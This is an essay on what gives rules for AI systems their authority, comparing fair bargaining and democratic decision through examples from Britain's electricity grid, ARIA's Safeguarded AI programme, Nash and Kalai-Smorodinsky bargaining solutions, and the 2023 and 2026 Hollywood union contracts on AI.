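# Fair Bargaining or Democratic Decision: What Gives Rules for AI Their Authority

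## What gives a rule for AI authority: agreement or a democratic decision

Governments, regulators and companies are writing rules that limit what AI systems may do. These rules affect people who did not help write them, some of whom will dislike them. There are two main ways to justify a rule to these people. One is to show that the affected parties reached a fair bargain over it, or would have reached one. The other is to show that the public decided on it by voting and open discussion. Political philosophers developed both justifications for states and their laws. Bagg and Knight (2014), in *Legitimacy*, describe the general question there as why anyone may tell anyone else what to do.

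One example is Britain's electricity grid, which runs at a frequency of about 50 hertz. When a large power station fails, the frequency drops, and a deep enough drop causes blackouts. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs the grid, buys two kinds of protection: inertia, which heavy spinning machines supply and which slows the drop, and fast reserves such as batteries. In *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026), the energy regulator Ofgem approved a new balance between them, with less inertia and 200 megawatts more fast reserve. NESO estimates that lower inertia will save up to £96 million a year. It also calculates that the risk of the frequency falling below 49.2 hertz drops from once in 7.3 years under the old policy to once in 23 years with the extra reserve.

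Suppose an AI system took over the balancing, under a rule that it may never let that risk rise above once in 23 years. Someone who depends on a ventilator at home might want a limit of once in a century. The owner of a cold store with its own generators might prefer once in five years and a smaller bill. Caution is expensive. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* puts British balancing costs at over £3 billion a year, and describes operators who keep fossil fuel plants ready while renewable power goes to waste. So both people have a case against the rule and can ask why they should accept it. They will have to live with it because the controller cannot do anything else, but that doesn't give them a reason to accept it.

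### Authority, legitimacy, fairness and compliance

Authority is the standing to make rules that other people have a duty to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates it with a speed limit. When a body with authority sets the limit at 55 miles an hour, drivers acquire a duty to obey it. Philosophers call this duty content-independent because it comes from who made the rule, so drivers would also have had to obey a limit of 50 or 60. This matters for a risk cap because nobody can show that once in 23 years is right and once in 20 is wrong.

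Legitimacy is weaker than authority. A rule is legitimate if it is morally permissible to impose and enforce it. When a grid is failing, an operator might cut off one district to save the rest. Most people would probably call that permissible but hesitate to say that the residents owed the operator obedience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) shows that usage varies. Allen Buchanan separates legitimacy from authority in much this way, whereas for Joseph Raz a legitimate authority creates the obligations it claims to create.

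Some philosophers doubt that any state has authority in the full sense. A 2014 post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians says the dominant view is that some governments have legitimacy but none have authority. A libertarian blog is not a neutral source on this, and philosophers still actively defend a duty to obey. But if the sceptics are right, the most anyone can show is that enforcing an AI rule is permissible.

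Fairness of content concerns what a rule does to people, whoever made it. A rule can be fair in this sense without having authority or legitimacy, and it can have both and still be unfair. If the controller's programmers, on their own initiative, write in a cap that happens to share cost and risk fairly among households and regions, its content is fair even though nobody gave them the standing to choose it. Parliament does have that standing, but it could hold a proper debate and vote and still pass an unfair cap that protects London and leaves the Highlands with frequent cuts. The machine would comply perfectly in either case because it enforces whatever cap it is given, so compliance is not evidence that a rule is fair or has authority.

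Philosophers disagree about whether a just social order can be illegitimate. Philip Pettit holds that a just social order is illegitimate if the state imposes it in the wrong way. John Rawls allowed that institutions can be legitimate and unjust, but thought that just institutions are always legitimate.

The sociologist Max Weber used "legitimacy" to mean the public's belief in a rule. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) also takes a sociological view. It recommends placing AI rules in the forums that a public already credits with making and revising rules, on the ground that claims of authority come with the venue. This advice is useful for getting people to accept a rule, but it doesn't establish whether they would be right to accept it.

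### Agreement

Actual agreement is the simplest kind. Consenting to a rule is much like making a promise, because the person takes on a duty that nobody else had to impose. But requiring actual consent gives everyone a veto. Someone who wants a stable grid without paying for it could decline. Defenders of consent accept something close to this result. A. John Simmons, the best known of them, concludes that existing states mostly lack the consent they would need to have authority.

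In tacit agreement, silence counts as consent. If the chair of a board meeting proposes a date and asks for objections, the members who stay quiet have agreed. Simmons argues that silence counts only if everybody understands that it will be taken as consent, it is clear how and when to object, and objecting is neither difficult nor ruinous for the person who objects. NESO's consultation on the 2025 grid plan drew seven responses. Everyone else's silence does not meet these conditions, because the consultation was with industry and hardly any household can have known that its silence might be taken as consent.

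David Hume's reply to a similar argument about states suggests that staying connected to the mains does not count as consent. He imagined a man who has been carried onto a ship against his will and can leave only by jumping into a stormy sea. The man's staying aboard does not show that he accepts the captain's authority. One objection to Hume is that people do bind themselves under pressure, as soldiers do when they promise to lay down their arms in return for their lives. But the soldiers expressly make a promise, which neither the man on the ship nor a household that pays its electricity bill has done.

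A hypothetical agreement is one that nobody made but that people would make under stated conditions. Immanuel Kant used the idea to test laws, asking whether everyone could have consented to them. The idea is attractive because it doesn't require anyone's actual consent, but Ronald Dworkin objects that without actual consent there is no agreement at all. Much then depends on the stated conditions: what the imagined parties know, what they want, and what each of them gets if the talks fail, which bargaining theorists call the disagreement point.

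The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* distinguishes two traditions that specify these conditions differently. Contractarians, from Thomas Hobbes to David Gauthier, imagine self-interested parties who accept rules because each gains. Contractualists, such as Kant, Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, imagine people who respect one another as equals and look for rules they can justify to each person.

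The grid example shows how much these can differ. In a contractarian bargain, the cold-store owner has generators on site, so loses little if there is no agreement and can hold out for a looser cap, while the ventilator user cannot hold out at all. Rawls objected that bargaining without constraints gives "to each according to his threat advantage". Gauthier, himself a contractarian, tried to meet this objection by requiring that nobody start from a position gained by making others worse off. That would rule out a party who had sabotaged the grid beforehand, but not obviously one who had merely bought a generator. Contractarians also have trouble with people who bring little to the bargain. Critics point out that a contract for mutual advantage may leave out the severely disabled altogether.

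A contractualist would ask whether the ventilator user could reasonably accept the cap, and would not count the generators as bargaining power. But equal respect then has to come from outside the agreement, because the contract gives no reason to treat others as equals to a party who does not already care about doing so.

### A democratic decision

Democratic authorization does not require unanimity. Everyone bound by the rule has an equal say in making it, directly or through elected representatives, and those on the losing side must follow it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, paraphrasing Bernard Manin, describes such theories as resting on the participation of all, whereas consent theories rest on the will of all. The ventilator user therefore has a say in the decision but cannot veto it.

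On one account, a democratic decision gets its authority from the equal vote. If the procedure for adding up preferences is fair, the result fairly binds the losing side, since nobody's preference weighed more than theirs. It is disputed why this should bind people when a coin toss, which is also fair, would not. On another account, the authority comes from public deliberation, in which people give reasons to one another, answer objections and revise their proposals before anyone decides. A snap referendum on the 49.2-hertz cap, held before anyone had explained what the number meant, could satisfy a theorist who cares only about equal votes, but a deliberative democrat would give it little weight. A thoughtful public discussion that never reached a vote would lack the equal vote that the first account requires. A theory can easily require both deliberation and an equal vote, and some theorists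 add a condition on the quality of the results.

The two families overlap. John Locke thought that people who consent to form a political body thereby bind themselves to its majority, so on his view voting gets its authority from agreement. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) also combines contract and democracy, in this case for AI. It argues that rightful authority must come from those subject to it, through "participatory consent", and calls for representative institutions and a right to withhold obedience from systems that overstep their bounds. If one person's refusal would not stop a rule under such a proposal, "consent" plays the role that participation plays in democratic theory.

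Expertise is a rival to both agreement and democratic decision as a source of authority, and a tempting one on a subject like grid frequency. Raz argued that the normal way to show that someone has authority over you is to show that you would act better on the reasons that already apply to you by following their directives than by relying on your own judgment. Stephen Darwall's counterexample is a good financial adviser, whose clients would probably do better to follow the advice but are not answerable to the adviser if they ignore it. One of Raz's replies is that such advice is conditional on wanting the money. Similarly, engineers can say what once in 23 years would cost compared with once in 50, but they cannot determine by engineering alone how much that difference is worth, and to whom.

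### Where the value choice enters the machine

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of designs that separate these two matters using three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world, including what remains uncertain. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks the system, or each of its outputs, against the specification and issues a proof or a bound on the probability of failure; an output takes effect only after the verifier approves it. On the grid, the world model would describe how frequency responds when generators fail, the specification would state the cap, and the verifier would show that a proposed schedule stays within it. Because the proof is about the world model, the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

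The value choice is in the specification. A proof that a controller keeps to a cap of once in 23 years can be just as good as a proof that another keeps to once in seven, so checking the proofs cannot settle which cap to choose. Someone must also choose which events the specification covers. The British grid standard, as Ofgem (2026) describes it, lists "secured events" and obliges NESO to run the system so that none of them would push it past set limits. The list leaves out some events. NESO does not pay to secure the grid against every case of several failures at once, because it concludes that doing so would double its spending on fast reserve, and somebody decided that this was too much.

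Dalrymple and colleagues say that collective deliberation should ideally determine the risk criteria. Nora Ammann, who directs a British research programme building tools for such designs, asks how these choices can become legitimate for the people they affect. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann proposes to study both public deliberation and bargaining formulas, and hopes for specifications "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection". That phrase describes a hypothetical agreement. Deliberation could count as either agreement or democratic decision, depending on who takes part and whether it ends in a decision.

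### Three roles for a bargain

If delegates for households, heavy industry, generators and the grid operator agree on a number, the standard their agreement must meet depends on what happens to it next.

The result of the talks could serve as advice to Parliament, which would learn what these groups can accept and might still choose a figure of once in 50 years. If the talks were lopsided, Parliament would have received poor advice, but nobody would have a duty to follow the negotiated number.

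It could instead be a draft that takes effect only if Parliament, a regulator or the voters approve it. The approving body then supplies the authority. The drafters still have a good deal of influence, because they choose the only option put forward for approval. How much influence they have depends on whether the approving body can amend the draft and on what happens if it rejects the draft.

NESO's plan was a draft of this kind, although no bargain produced it. NESO wrote it and consulted industry, and an expert panel recommended it, with four members in favour and three abstaining. Ofgem ran a further consultation, took advice from an outside engineer, and in December 2025 declined to approve the plan. NESO returned in March 2026 with more evidence and a slower timetable, which extended the trial of lower inertia from five weeks to at least ten, and Ofgem approved that version in May.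 Ofgem's power to refuse therefore changed the rule. Ofgem is not an elected legislature, but its claim to decide comes through statute from an elected Parliament.

Finally, the bargain could replace enactment. The number becomes the rule when the delegates sign, or when a formula computes it from their stated preferences, and the controller starts using it. There is no later vote to correct a defect in the talks, so any authority the rule has must come from the bargain, including its authority over people who had no delegate in the room. In an intermediate case, a legislature first passes a law that hands the decision to the bargainers. Some of the rule's authority then still comes from the vote. How much probably depends on how narrowly the law defined the task and whether the legislature can take the decision back.

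## Bargaining over a safety specification in Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

In October 2024 Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds speculative research, offered money for formulas that could settle disputes over what an AI system may do. The offer was part of Safeguarded AI, the £59 million programme that Ammann now directs. ARIA asked which "quantitative bargaining solutions" could "navigate irreconcilable differences in stakeholders' goals, risk tolerances, and preferences". In the same list of open problems, it asked for tools that would let representative groups deliberate and decide on safety specifications and acceptable risks. It did not say what should happen if a formula produced one blackout cap and such a group chose another.

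ARIA set aside £3.4 million for two to six teams to work for up to 18 months. It planned to judge them by how much they shaped the design and deployment of Safeguarded AI systems, both during the programme and afterwards. A formula could pass that test once engineers built it into a gatekeeper, whether or not anyone had a duty to respect the result. The gatekeeper is the component that lets an AI system act only when the action meets the safety specification.

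Ammann's programme later funded six teams. The computer scientist Markus Brill leads Aggregating Safety Preferences for AI Systems (ASPAI), which works on combining conflicting preferences. Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation leads a team working on deliberation. The other four work on formal models of society, the governance of AI research organisations, AI that follows the law, and ways to verify safety without exposing private data.

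### What the ASPAI researchers have published

ASPAI's work so far draws more on voting theory than on bargaining theory. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) study what they call collective consent. Each voter scores every option and marks the ones they find acceptable. The method rules out an option if too few people accept it, if it disproportionately burdens a minority, or if a clearly better option exists. Under the minority rule they favour, a cohesive group of s voters among n can block a share s/(n − s) of the options, whatever everyone else reports. Twenty voters in a hundred could block up to a quarter of the options, and ten could block up to a ninth. An option survives only if at least half the voters accept it.

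Dong and colleagues compared several rules on five datasets, one of which contains 60 test cases built from a survey of 301 people about who should get priority for a kidney. In 37 of those cases, a plain majority threshold let through at least one option that a minority could have blocked with a veto proportional to its size. A proportional veto without a threshold let through an option that fewer than half the voters accepted in all 60 cases. The rule that combined the threshold and the veto avoided both faults. All this assumes that voters answer honestly, which they may not if exaggerating would help them. Dong and colleagues also treat the result as a shortlist from which somebody else later picks the option to adopt, which leaves open who should make that decision.

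Paul Goldberg, another member of the team, has worked on a method that asks much less of stakeholders. In *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026) imagine a developer who has several versions of a system and can send each request to a version chosen at random. Stakeholders say only yes or no to a proposed mixture of versions. The procedure either finds a mixture they all accept or proves that none exists.

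Often no option is acceptable to everyone. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, describe a cautious chatbot that gives harmful replies to 0.1% of risky prompts but refuses 15% of harmless requests, and a permissive one with rates of 0.9% and 3%. Sending 55% of conversations to the cautious version satisfies both a safety team that allows 0.5% harmful replies and a customer who allows 10% refusals. If a regulator then caps harmful replies at 0.3%, at least 75% of conversations must go to the cautious version, but the customer will accept no more than about 58%, so no mixture suits everyone.

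The developer still has to deploy something. In this paper, Teh and Goldberg minimize the size of the violations, so they prefer a mixture that is 75% cautious, which misses the customer's limit by two percentage points, to the cautious version alone, which misses it by five. In a companion paper, *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (2026), they instead count the stakeholders who say no, regardless of how badly each one misses out, because a small total violation can hide many people who each fall just short. Both objectives are sensible, and there is no mathematical reason to choose one over the other.

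The companion paper also shows that, with three or more versions to choose from, a developer who uses a fixed method to pick whom to consult can guarantee nothing to the people it leaves out, however many questions it asks those it consults. A random sample gives the people left out some protection, and for a given percentage error the sample need not grow with the population.

Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules*, apply the same tools to two existing methods of training language models from people's comparisons of answers. One axiom they test is monotonicity, which requires that an answer not become less likely because someone ranks it higher. Direct Preference Optimization always satisfies this axiom, but Nash Learning from Human Feedback can violate it when the setting that keeps the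 model close to its starting point is too weak. Axioms are useful here because they expose a specific fault that nobody would have wanted and few would have noticed.

In the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann still asks for bargaining solutions as well as deliberation. But AI had advanced faster than the programme expected, and early international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building mathematical tools, and dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems. The programme, which ends in late 2027, is now putting £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. People are less likely to disagree over whether an encryption library should leak than over a blackout cap, so the programme is probably now less likely to try out a bargained specification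 on people who have a real dispute.

### Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky, and Gauthier

The formal theory of bargaining solutions starts with John Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Nash reduced a negotiation between two parties to the set of utilities they could reach by agreement and the disagreement point. Utility here measures how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another, and it covers gambles. If a party would as soon have some option for certain as toss a coin between its best and worst outcomes, that option has a utility halfway between theirs. Nash wanted a rule that would select one outcome in every such problem, and he required it to satisfy four axioms:

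- Efficiency: no other feasible agreement gives one party more without giving the other less.
- Symmetry: if the two parties are in interchangeable positions, they get equal utility.
- Invariance to scale: stretching or shifting one party's utility scale, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options disappear but the selected one remains, the rule still selects it.

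Nash proved that exactly one rule satisfies all four, provided the parties can also agree on lotteries between options. For each possible agreement, the rule subtracts each party's disagreement utility from its utility under that agreement, then multiplies the two gains. It selects the agreement with the largest product.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to the fourth axiom in 1975. Suppose two parties can reach utilities of (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) or (1, 0), or any lottery between these, and get nothing if they fail to agree. Nash's solution gives each of them 0.75. Then an invention makes (1, 0.7) possible. For any utility the first party gets, the second can now get at least as much as before. Yet Nash's solution moves to (1, 0.7), which lowers the second party's utility from 0.75 to 0.7.

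Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with an axiom of monotonicity. If one party's opportunities improve in this way while the other's best possible result stays the same, the first party must not end up with less. Together with Nash's other three axioms, this again leaves exactly one rule. Under this rule, each party's maximum is the most it could get without pushing the other below its disagreement utility. Both parties move from the disagreement point towards their maximums in equal proportion, as far as the feasible set allows. In the example above, each party would go from 0.75 to about 0.77.

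The philosopher David Gauthier reached nearly the same solution from moral theory. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he defined a party's relative concession as the gap between its best possible result and what it actually gets, divided by the gap between its best possible result and its disagreement utility. Gauthier argued that rational bargainers would settle on the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. With two parties, this normally gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome, because if one side concedes a larger fraction than the other, a small shift in its favour reduces the largest concession. Such shifts are possible until the fractions are equal. With three or more parties, the two solutions can differ, because equal concessions may leave room to help one party without making anyone else worse off. Gauthier limited both the positions parties may start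 from and what each may claim.

### A worked example

Let x be the degree of autonomy that a safety specification allows a grid controller. At 0 a human approves every action, and at 1 the controller acts alone. The operators save money as autonomy rises, and their utility is x. The residents prefer human control, and their utility is the square root of (1 − x). If they reach no agreement, both get a utility of 0.

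Nash's solution maximizes x√(1 − x), which gives x = 2/3. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same proportion of its best possible utility. That utility is 1 for both sides, so x = √(1 − x), which gives x ≈ 0.618. Each side then gives up about 38% of its best possible utility, whereas under Nash's solution the operators would give up 33% and the residents 42%. A third approach picks the level with the largest sum of the two utilities. In a majority vote, if everybody votes for the level they like best, the larger group gets exactly the level it wants.

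| Rule | Autonomy x | Operators' utility | Residents' utility | x if breakdown gives operators 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.577 | 0.767 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.733 |
| Largest sum | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Majority vote, more operators | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority vote, more residents | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The bargaining solutions are attractive here because both give each side well over half of what it could have hoped for, and neither lets a bare majority take everything. A legislature might well compromise too, but majority rule does not require it to.

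Maximizing the sum of utilities, which the economist John Harsanyi's utilitarian theorem supports, also produces a compromise in this case, but the result depends on how the utilities are scaled. If the residents' utilities run from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the point with the largest sum moves from 0.75 to 0. Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution do not move, because neither compares the size of one party's gain with the other's. Anyone who adds utilities must first decide how much a resident's worry counts against an operator's saving.

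### What the formulas take as given

The axioms guarantee that a rule treats its inputs consistently. Efficiency ensures that the parties waste nothing, and symmetry ensures that the rule does not favour a party because of its name. But somebody must first supply the parties, their utilities, the feasible set and the disagreement point, and in the grid example each of these inputs affects the answer.

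The last column of the table shows the effect of the disagreement point. If the operators can get 0.3 without an agreement, perhaps by running an older automatic system, Nash's solution rises from 0.667 to 0.767. The operators keep their 0.3, and the formula divides the remaining range in the same proportions as before. The residents' utility drops from 0.577 to 0.483, although their own situation and wishes have not changed. The axioms do not address the moral question of whether a party should gain in this way from a stronger fallback.

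The residents end up with a more autonomous controller because they are more afraid of risk, which is awkward for a safety specification. With the utility function above, they would as soon accept 0.75 for certain as toss a coin between full autonomy and none, so they would accept quite a bad result to avoid a gamble. If they were indifferent to risk, their utility would be 1 − x, and both bargaining solutions would give 0.5. This gives them a reason to lie, because a delegate who hides their fear and reports 1 − x gets them 0.5, which by their true utilities is much better than 0.667.

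The result also depends on who has a seat and how many seats each group gets, which must be decided before any calculation. Suppose the residents send two delegates with identical preferences, one for the towns and one for the countryside, and each has a separate seat. The Nash product now includes the residents' utility twice, and the solution falls from 0.667 to 0.5. With eight such delegates it would fall to 0.2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays at 0.618 however many identical delegates there are, which might be a reason to prefer it if groups could add delegates to gain influence. But no formula takes account of people without a delegate. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, which ARIA cited in its request for bargaining solutions, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) start from everyone whom an AI system will affect. They note that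 some of these people, such as small children, would need others to represent them.

The outcome can also depend on which options are considered feasible. Suppose the engineers announce that they cannot verify the controller's safety at autonomy levels above 0.7. Nash's solution stays at 0.667, since that level is still available. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution falls from 0.618 to about 0.50, because the best result the operators could hope for is now lower. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, whoever decides which options are feasible can therefore shift the outcome by excluding levels of autonomy that the rule would never have selected. Nash's rule avoids this particular problem because it satisfies the axiom that Kalai and Smorodinsky rejected.

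### Simulated bargaining over fairness

In 2026 *Bargaining Over Bias* applied Nash bargaining to a different specification, how fairly an AI system must treat different groups of people. System designers usually decide this alone. The paper instead proposes a Fairness Debt Contract, which makes three numbers negotiable: how large a disparity between groups to tolerate, how heavily to weigh harm, and how much accuracy to give up.

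The study compared four ways of negotiating these numbers in simulations with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds. A hybrid method performed best. It first uses medians to settle the scope of the negotiation, then applies Nash bargaining. The hybrid reached agreement in every round, while a rule requiring unanimity never did, roughly as critics of actual consent would expect. The hybrid also scored 4.06 on "social welfare", compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone.

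Welfare here means only the sum of the negotiating stakeholders' satisfaction with the terms. The study distinguishes it from what later happens to the groups that the system affects. If the system screened loan applications, a score of 4.06 would not show that any applicant had been treated more fairly. It is also unclear whether Nash bargaining failed at its own task. Nash's solution maximizes the product of the parties' gains, so it is not defective merely because another method produces a larger sum. In the grid example, too, the level with the largest sum leaves the residents worse off than the level Nash's solution selects.

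The simulations suggest that narrowing the range first can make agreement easier. They cannot show whether real people would accept the procedure, because the stakeholders were simulated.

### From fair axioms to a duty to obey

Suppose a gatekeeper enforces Nash's figure of 0.667, with no later vote, and a resident who wanted 0.2 asks why she should accept it. Someone shows her Nash's proof. The proof is valid, so if she accepts the four axioms and the inputs, she cannot consistently say that some other figure is the right solution to this bargaining problem.

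But she may not accept them. She might agree with Kalai and Smorodinsky about monotonicity, in which case 0.618 is the fair answer and 0.667 gives the operators too much. The operators can reply that her solution shifts when irrelevant options disappear. Each side has a theorem, and the theorems do not conflict, because each establishes only what follows from its own axioms. The parties could try to bargain over the axioms, but they would need a solution for that bargain too, and the same disagreement would come up again.

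A defender of the formula can fairly say that rejecting an axiom does not always release a person from an obligation. If the operators reject symmetry because they think their own interests should count double, a contractualist will call that unreasonable and hold them to the agreement anyway. This is a good reply to self-serving objections, but not to the resident, whose preference for monotonicity is reasonable. It also bases the operators' obligation on the claim that they could not reasonably reject the terms, rather than on the axioms, and that claim needs a separate argument.

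Even if the resident accepts every axiom and input and thinks 0.667 is the fair number, she can still ask who had the standing to impose it. If her delegate, with her authority, had promised in advance to accept whatever the formula produced, she could have a duty to abide by the result. But if the formula takes her preferences from a survey and calculates what she would have agreed to, nobody has made that promise on her behalf, so Dworkin's objection to hypothetical agreements applies.

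Voting may seem to have the same problem. The mathematician Kenneth May showed in 1952 that majority rule between two options also follows from a short list of axioms, which include treating all voters alike and both options alike. With three or more options, voting theory doesn't single out one method either. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which three well-known voting methods each rank a different option first on the same ballots. The problem persists because, as Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows, no method of combining rankings can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions unless it makes one person a dictator. A voter who prefers one of the losing methods could make much the same complaint as the resident.

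So if a vote binds the losing side, it cannot be because majority rule has better axioms than Nash's solution. Democrats have to argue that it binds the losers because they had an equal say in the decision, could try to persuade the others, and can campaign to reverse the result or change the voting system itself. None of this is true of a number that a formula computes once from people's stated preferences. It is also less true of some democracies than of others. If the operators outnumber the residents at every election, the residents get nothing each time, and the chance to campaign again may not be worth much to them. Either bargaining solution would give them a rule far more favourable to them.

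A legislature could write one of the formulas into law. It would have to state openly who the parties are, how to measure their utilities and which axioms to use, and a later legislature could change any of these choices. It would also have to decide whether the operators may count a fallback of 0.3 if they built it up to get better terms.

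## Hollywood's AI clauses and the influence of threats

Film and television writers and actors in the United States bargained over AI in their main contracts with the studios in 2023 and again in 2026. Both groups held long strikes in 2023, but neither struck in 2026. The writers belong to the Writers Guild of America (WGA) and the actors to SAG-AFTRA, while the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP) negotiates for the large studios and streaming services. Because the parties and much of the subject were the same, comparing the two rounds gives some idea of how much an AI rule depends on the harm each side can do to the other.

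### The 2023 strikes

*Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) explains that writers worried studios would generate first drafts with AI and hire people only to fix them, because studios pay much less for revising a script than for an original one. The guild asked for a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts, and on using its members' scripts to train AI. The studios rejected these proposals and offered annual meetings about new technology, according to a WGA (2023) table dated 1 May, just before the strike.

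Good Morning America's *Writers Guild sharply rebukes latest offer from Hollywood studios* reported that by late August, 113 days into the strike, the studios were promising that writers "will not be disadvantaged" if AI wrote part of a script. The guild turned that down too. The September contract (WGA, 2023) is much more specific. Under its rules, AI is not a writer, and a studio that gives a writer AI-generated text must disclose this and cannot use the text to reduce the writer's pay or credit. Someone hired to rewrite an AI screenplay gets at least the minimum fee for a whole screenplay, plus the supplement for starting without assigned material. Studios cannot require writers to use ChatGPT, and writers need the studio's consent to use it.

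The guild did not get its ban on training. Both sides reserved their legal rights on that point, and the studios agreed to discuss their use of AI at least twice a year if the guild asked.

The actors went on strike in July. SAG-AFTRA's *We're Fighting for the Survival of Our Profession* (2023) accused the studios of wanting to scan background actors, pay them for half a day, and use their likenesses forever without consent. The union wrote this to rally its members, and the AMPTP denied the accusation. The contract that ended the strike set rules for two kinds of AI performer. For digital replicas, which copy real actors, the union won consent requirements, with exceptions such as dubbing a performance into another language. To use a synthetic performer, which looks human but is not recognizable as any real person, a producer had to notify the union and bargain.

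Fran Drescher, then president of SAG-AFTRA, said the 118-day strike had given the union's negotiators "the necessary leverage", according to Next TV's *SAG-AFTRA Ratifies Pact With Studios With 78% of Vote*. The change in the studios' offers to the writers fits this explanation. The Directors Guild, however, won an AI clause in June 2023 without striking. But it was bargaining while the writers were on strike, so their strike may have helped it too.

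### The 2026 contracts

In 2026 the writers reached a deal after less than a month of talks, according to Michigan Public's *Hollywood studios reach a tentative agreement with writers union* (2026). Their health fund was short of money and was a key focus of the negotiations, according to the WGA's summary (2026). The studios agreed to contribute a projected $280 million more over four years. The 2023 AI rules stayed in place, with one addition in the contract text (WGA, 2026). A studio that sells an outside company a licence to train a commercial AI system on writers' scripts must now notify the guild and, if asked, discuss the licence, including "remuneration, if any". The clause does not give the guild a right to block the licence or insist on payment, and it does not cover a studio that trains its own model.

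The actors' union was expected to demand a "Tilly Tax", named after the AI-generated actress Tilly Norwood. It would have required a producer using a synthetic performer to pay into a fund what a union member would have earned in the role. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* reports that two studio sources said this was a nonstarter because the studios' use of synthetic performers was still hypothetical.

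The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) describes what the two sides agreed to instead. Producers state that they do not intend to use a synthetic performer in a role that a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. The synthetic performer must also add this value compared with a digital replica of a real actor, who would have to consent and be paid. So a producer who says a stunt is too dangerous for a human also has to explain why a replica would not work.

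The contract does not define the phrase, according to TheWrap's sources. A producer has to notify the union and bargain on a fixed schedule, and if they fail to agree, the union can take the case to an arbitrator. Damages can exceed what a human actor would have earned. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, expects the process to take about a month and thinks the delay and unpredictable damages will deter producers. That seems plausible for a film with a tight schedule, but less so for a studio that plans to use synthetic performers in dozens of productions, which could accept one arbitration to find out what the phrase means.

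The writers' rule on AI drafts is easier to enforce. The guild can take contract claims to arbitration too, but the arbitrator only has to decide whether the studio supplied AI text and what the minimum fee was. It is harder to find out that AI wrote the draft, because the writer depends on the studio to disclose it.

Another of the actors' new terms bars producers from using an actor's digital replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could refuse to work. Without this rule, a studio could keep filming with replicas of striking actors, and the next strike would cost it less. The rule does not cover synthetic performers, which are not copies of particular people.

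### What the ratification votes authorized

Members of both unions voted on each contract. The writers approved theirs by 8,435 votes to 90 in 2023, according to the union presidents Stiehm and Cullen (2023), and by 4,282 to 456 in 2026 (WGA, 2026). Broadcast's *More than 90% of writers' guild vote in favour of new contract* (2026) reports a membership of more than 11,000. The actors approved their 2023 contract with 78.33% in favour on a turnout of 38.15% (SAG-AFTRA, 2023). In 2026, 91.42% of returned ballots were in favour, according to SAG-AFTRA's *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* puts turnout at about 19%.

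| Vote | Yes, share of ballots | Turnout | Yes, share of those who could vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers 2023 | 98.9% | roughly 75%* | roughly 75%* |
| Writers 2026 | 90.4% | at most 43% | at most 39% |
| Actors 2023 | 78.3% | 38% | 30% |
| Actors 2026 | 91.4% | about 19% | about 17% |

*Assuming the guild had about as many members in 2023 as in 2026.

The actors' 2026 contract looks more popular than the 2023 one, but a much smaller share of the union voted for it. Members had less reason to vote in 2026, because everyone expected the contract to pass and nobody was on strike. The smaller share need not mean that the rest disliked the contract.

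Low turnout does not cancel a vote's authority if that authority comes from everyone's equal chance to take part. The abstainers also come closer to meeting Simmons's conditions for tacit consent than the households that said nothing about NESO's grid plan. *Voting Open* (Drescher and Crabtree-Ireland, 2023), in which the union's leaders urged a yes vote, reminded eligible members that they had been mailed a postcard with a voting PIN. Members knew about the vote and how to object. It is less clear that they could object without much risk, because a majority against the contract could have sent them back on strike.

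The ballot also covered the whole contract, so a writer who thought the new AI clause was worthless but needed health insurance had good reason to vote yes in 2026. The vote authorized the guild to sign the contract, including the AI clause, but it is poor evidence of what writers think of that clause.

The contract also applies to people who had no vote. Under American labour law, a recognized union bargains for everyone in the group of workers it represents, including non-members. An actor who starts in 2028 will work under terms that others approved two years earlier. The union's legal duty to represent these people fairly gives them some protection, but they did not authorize the contract.

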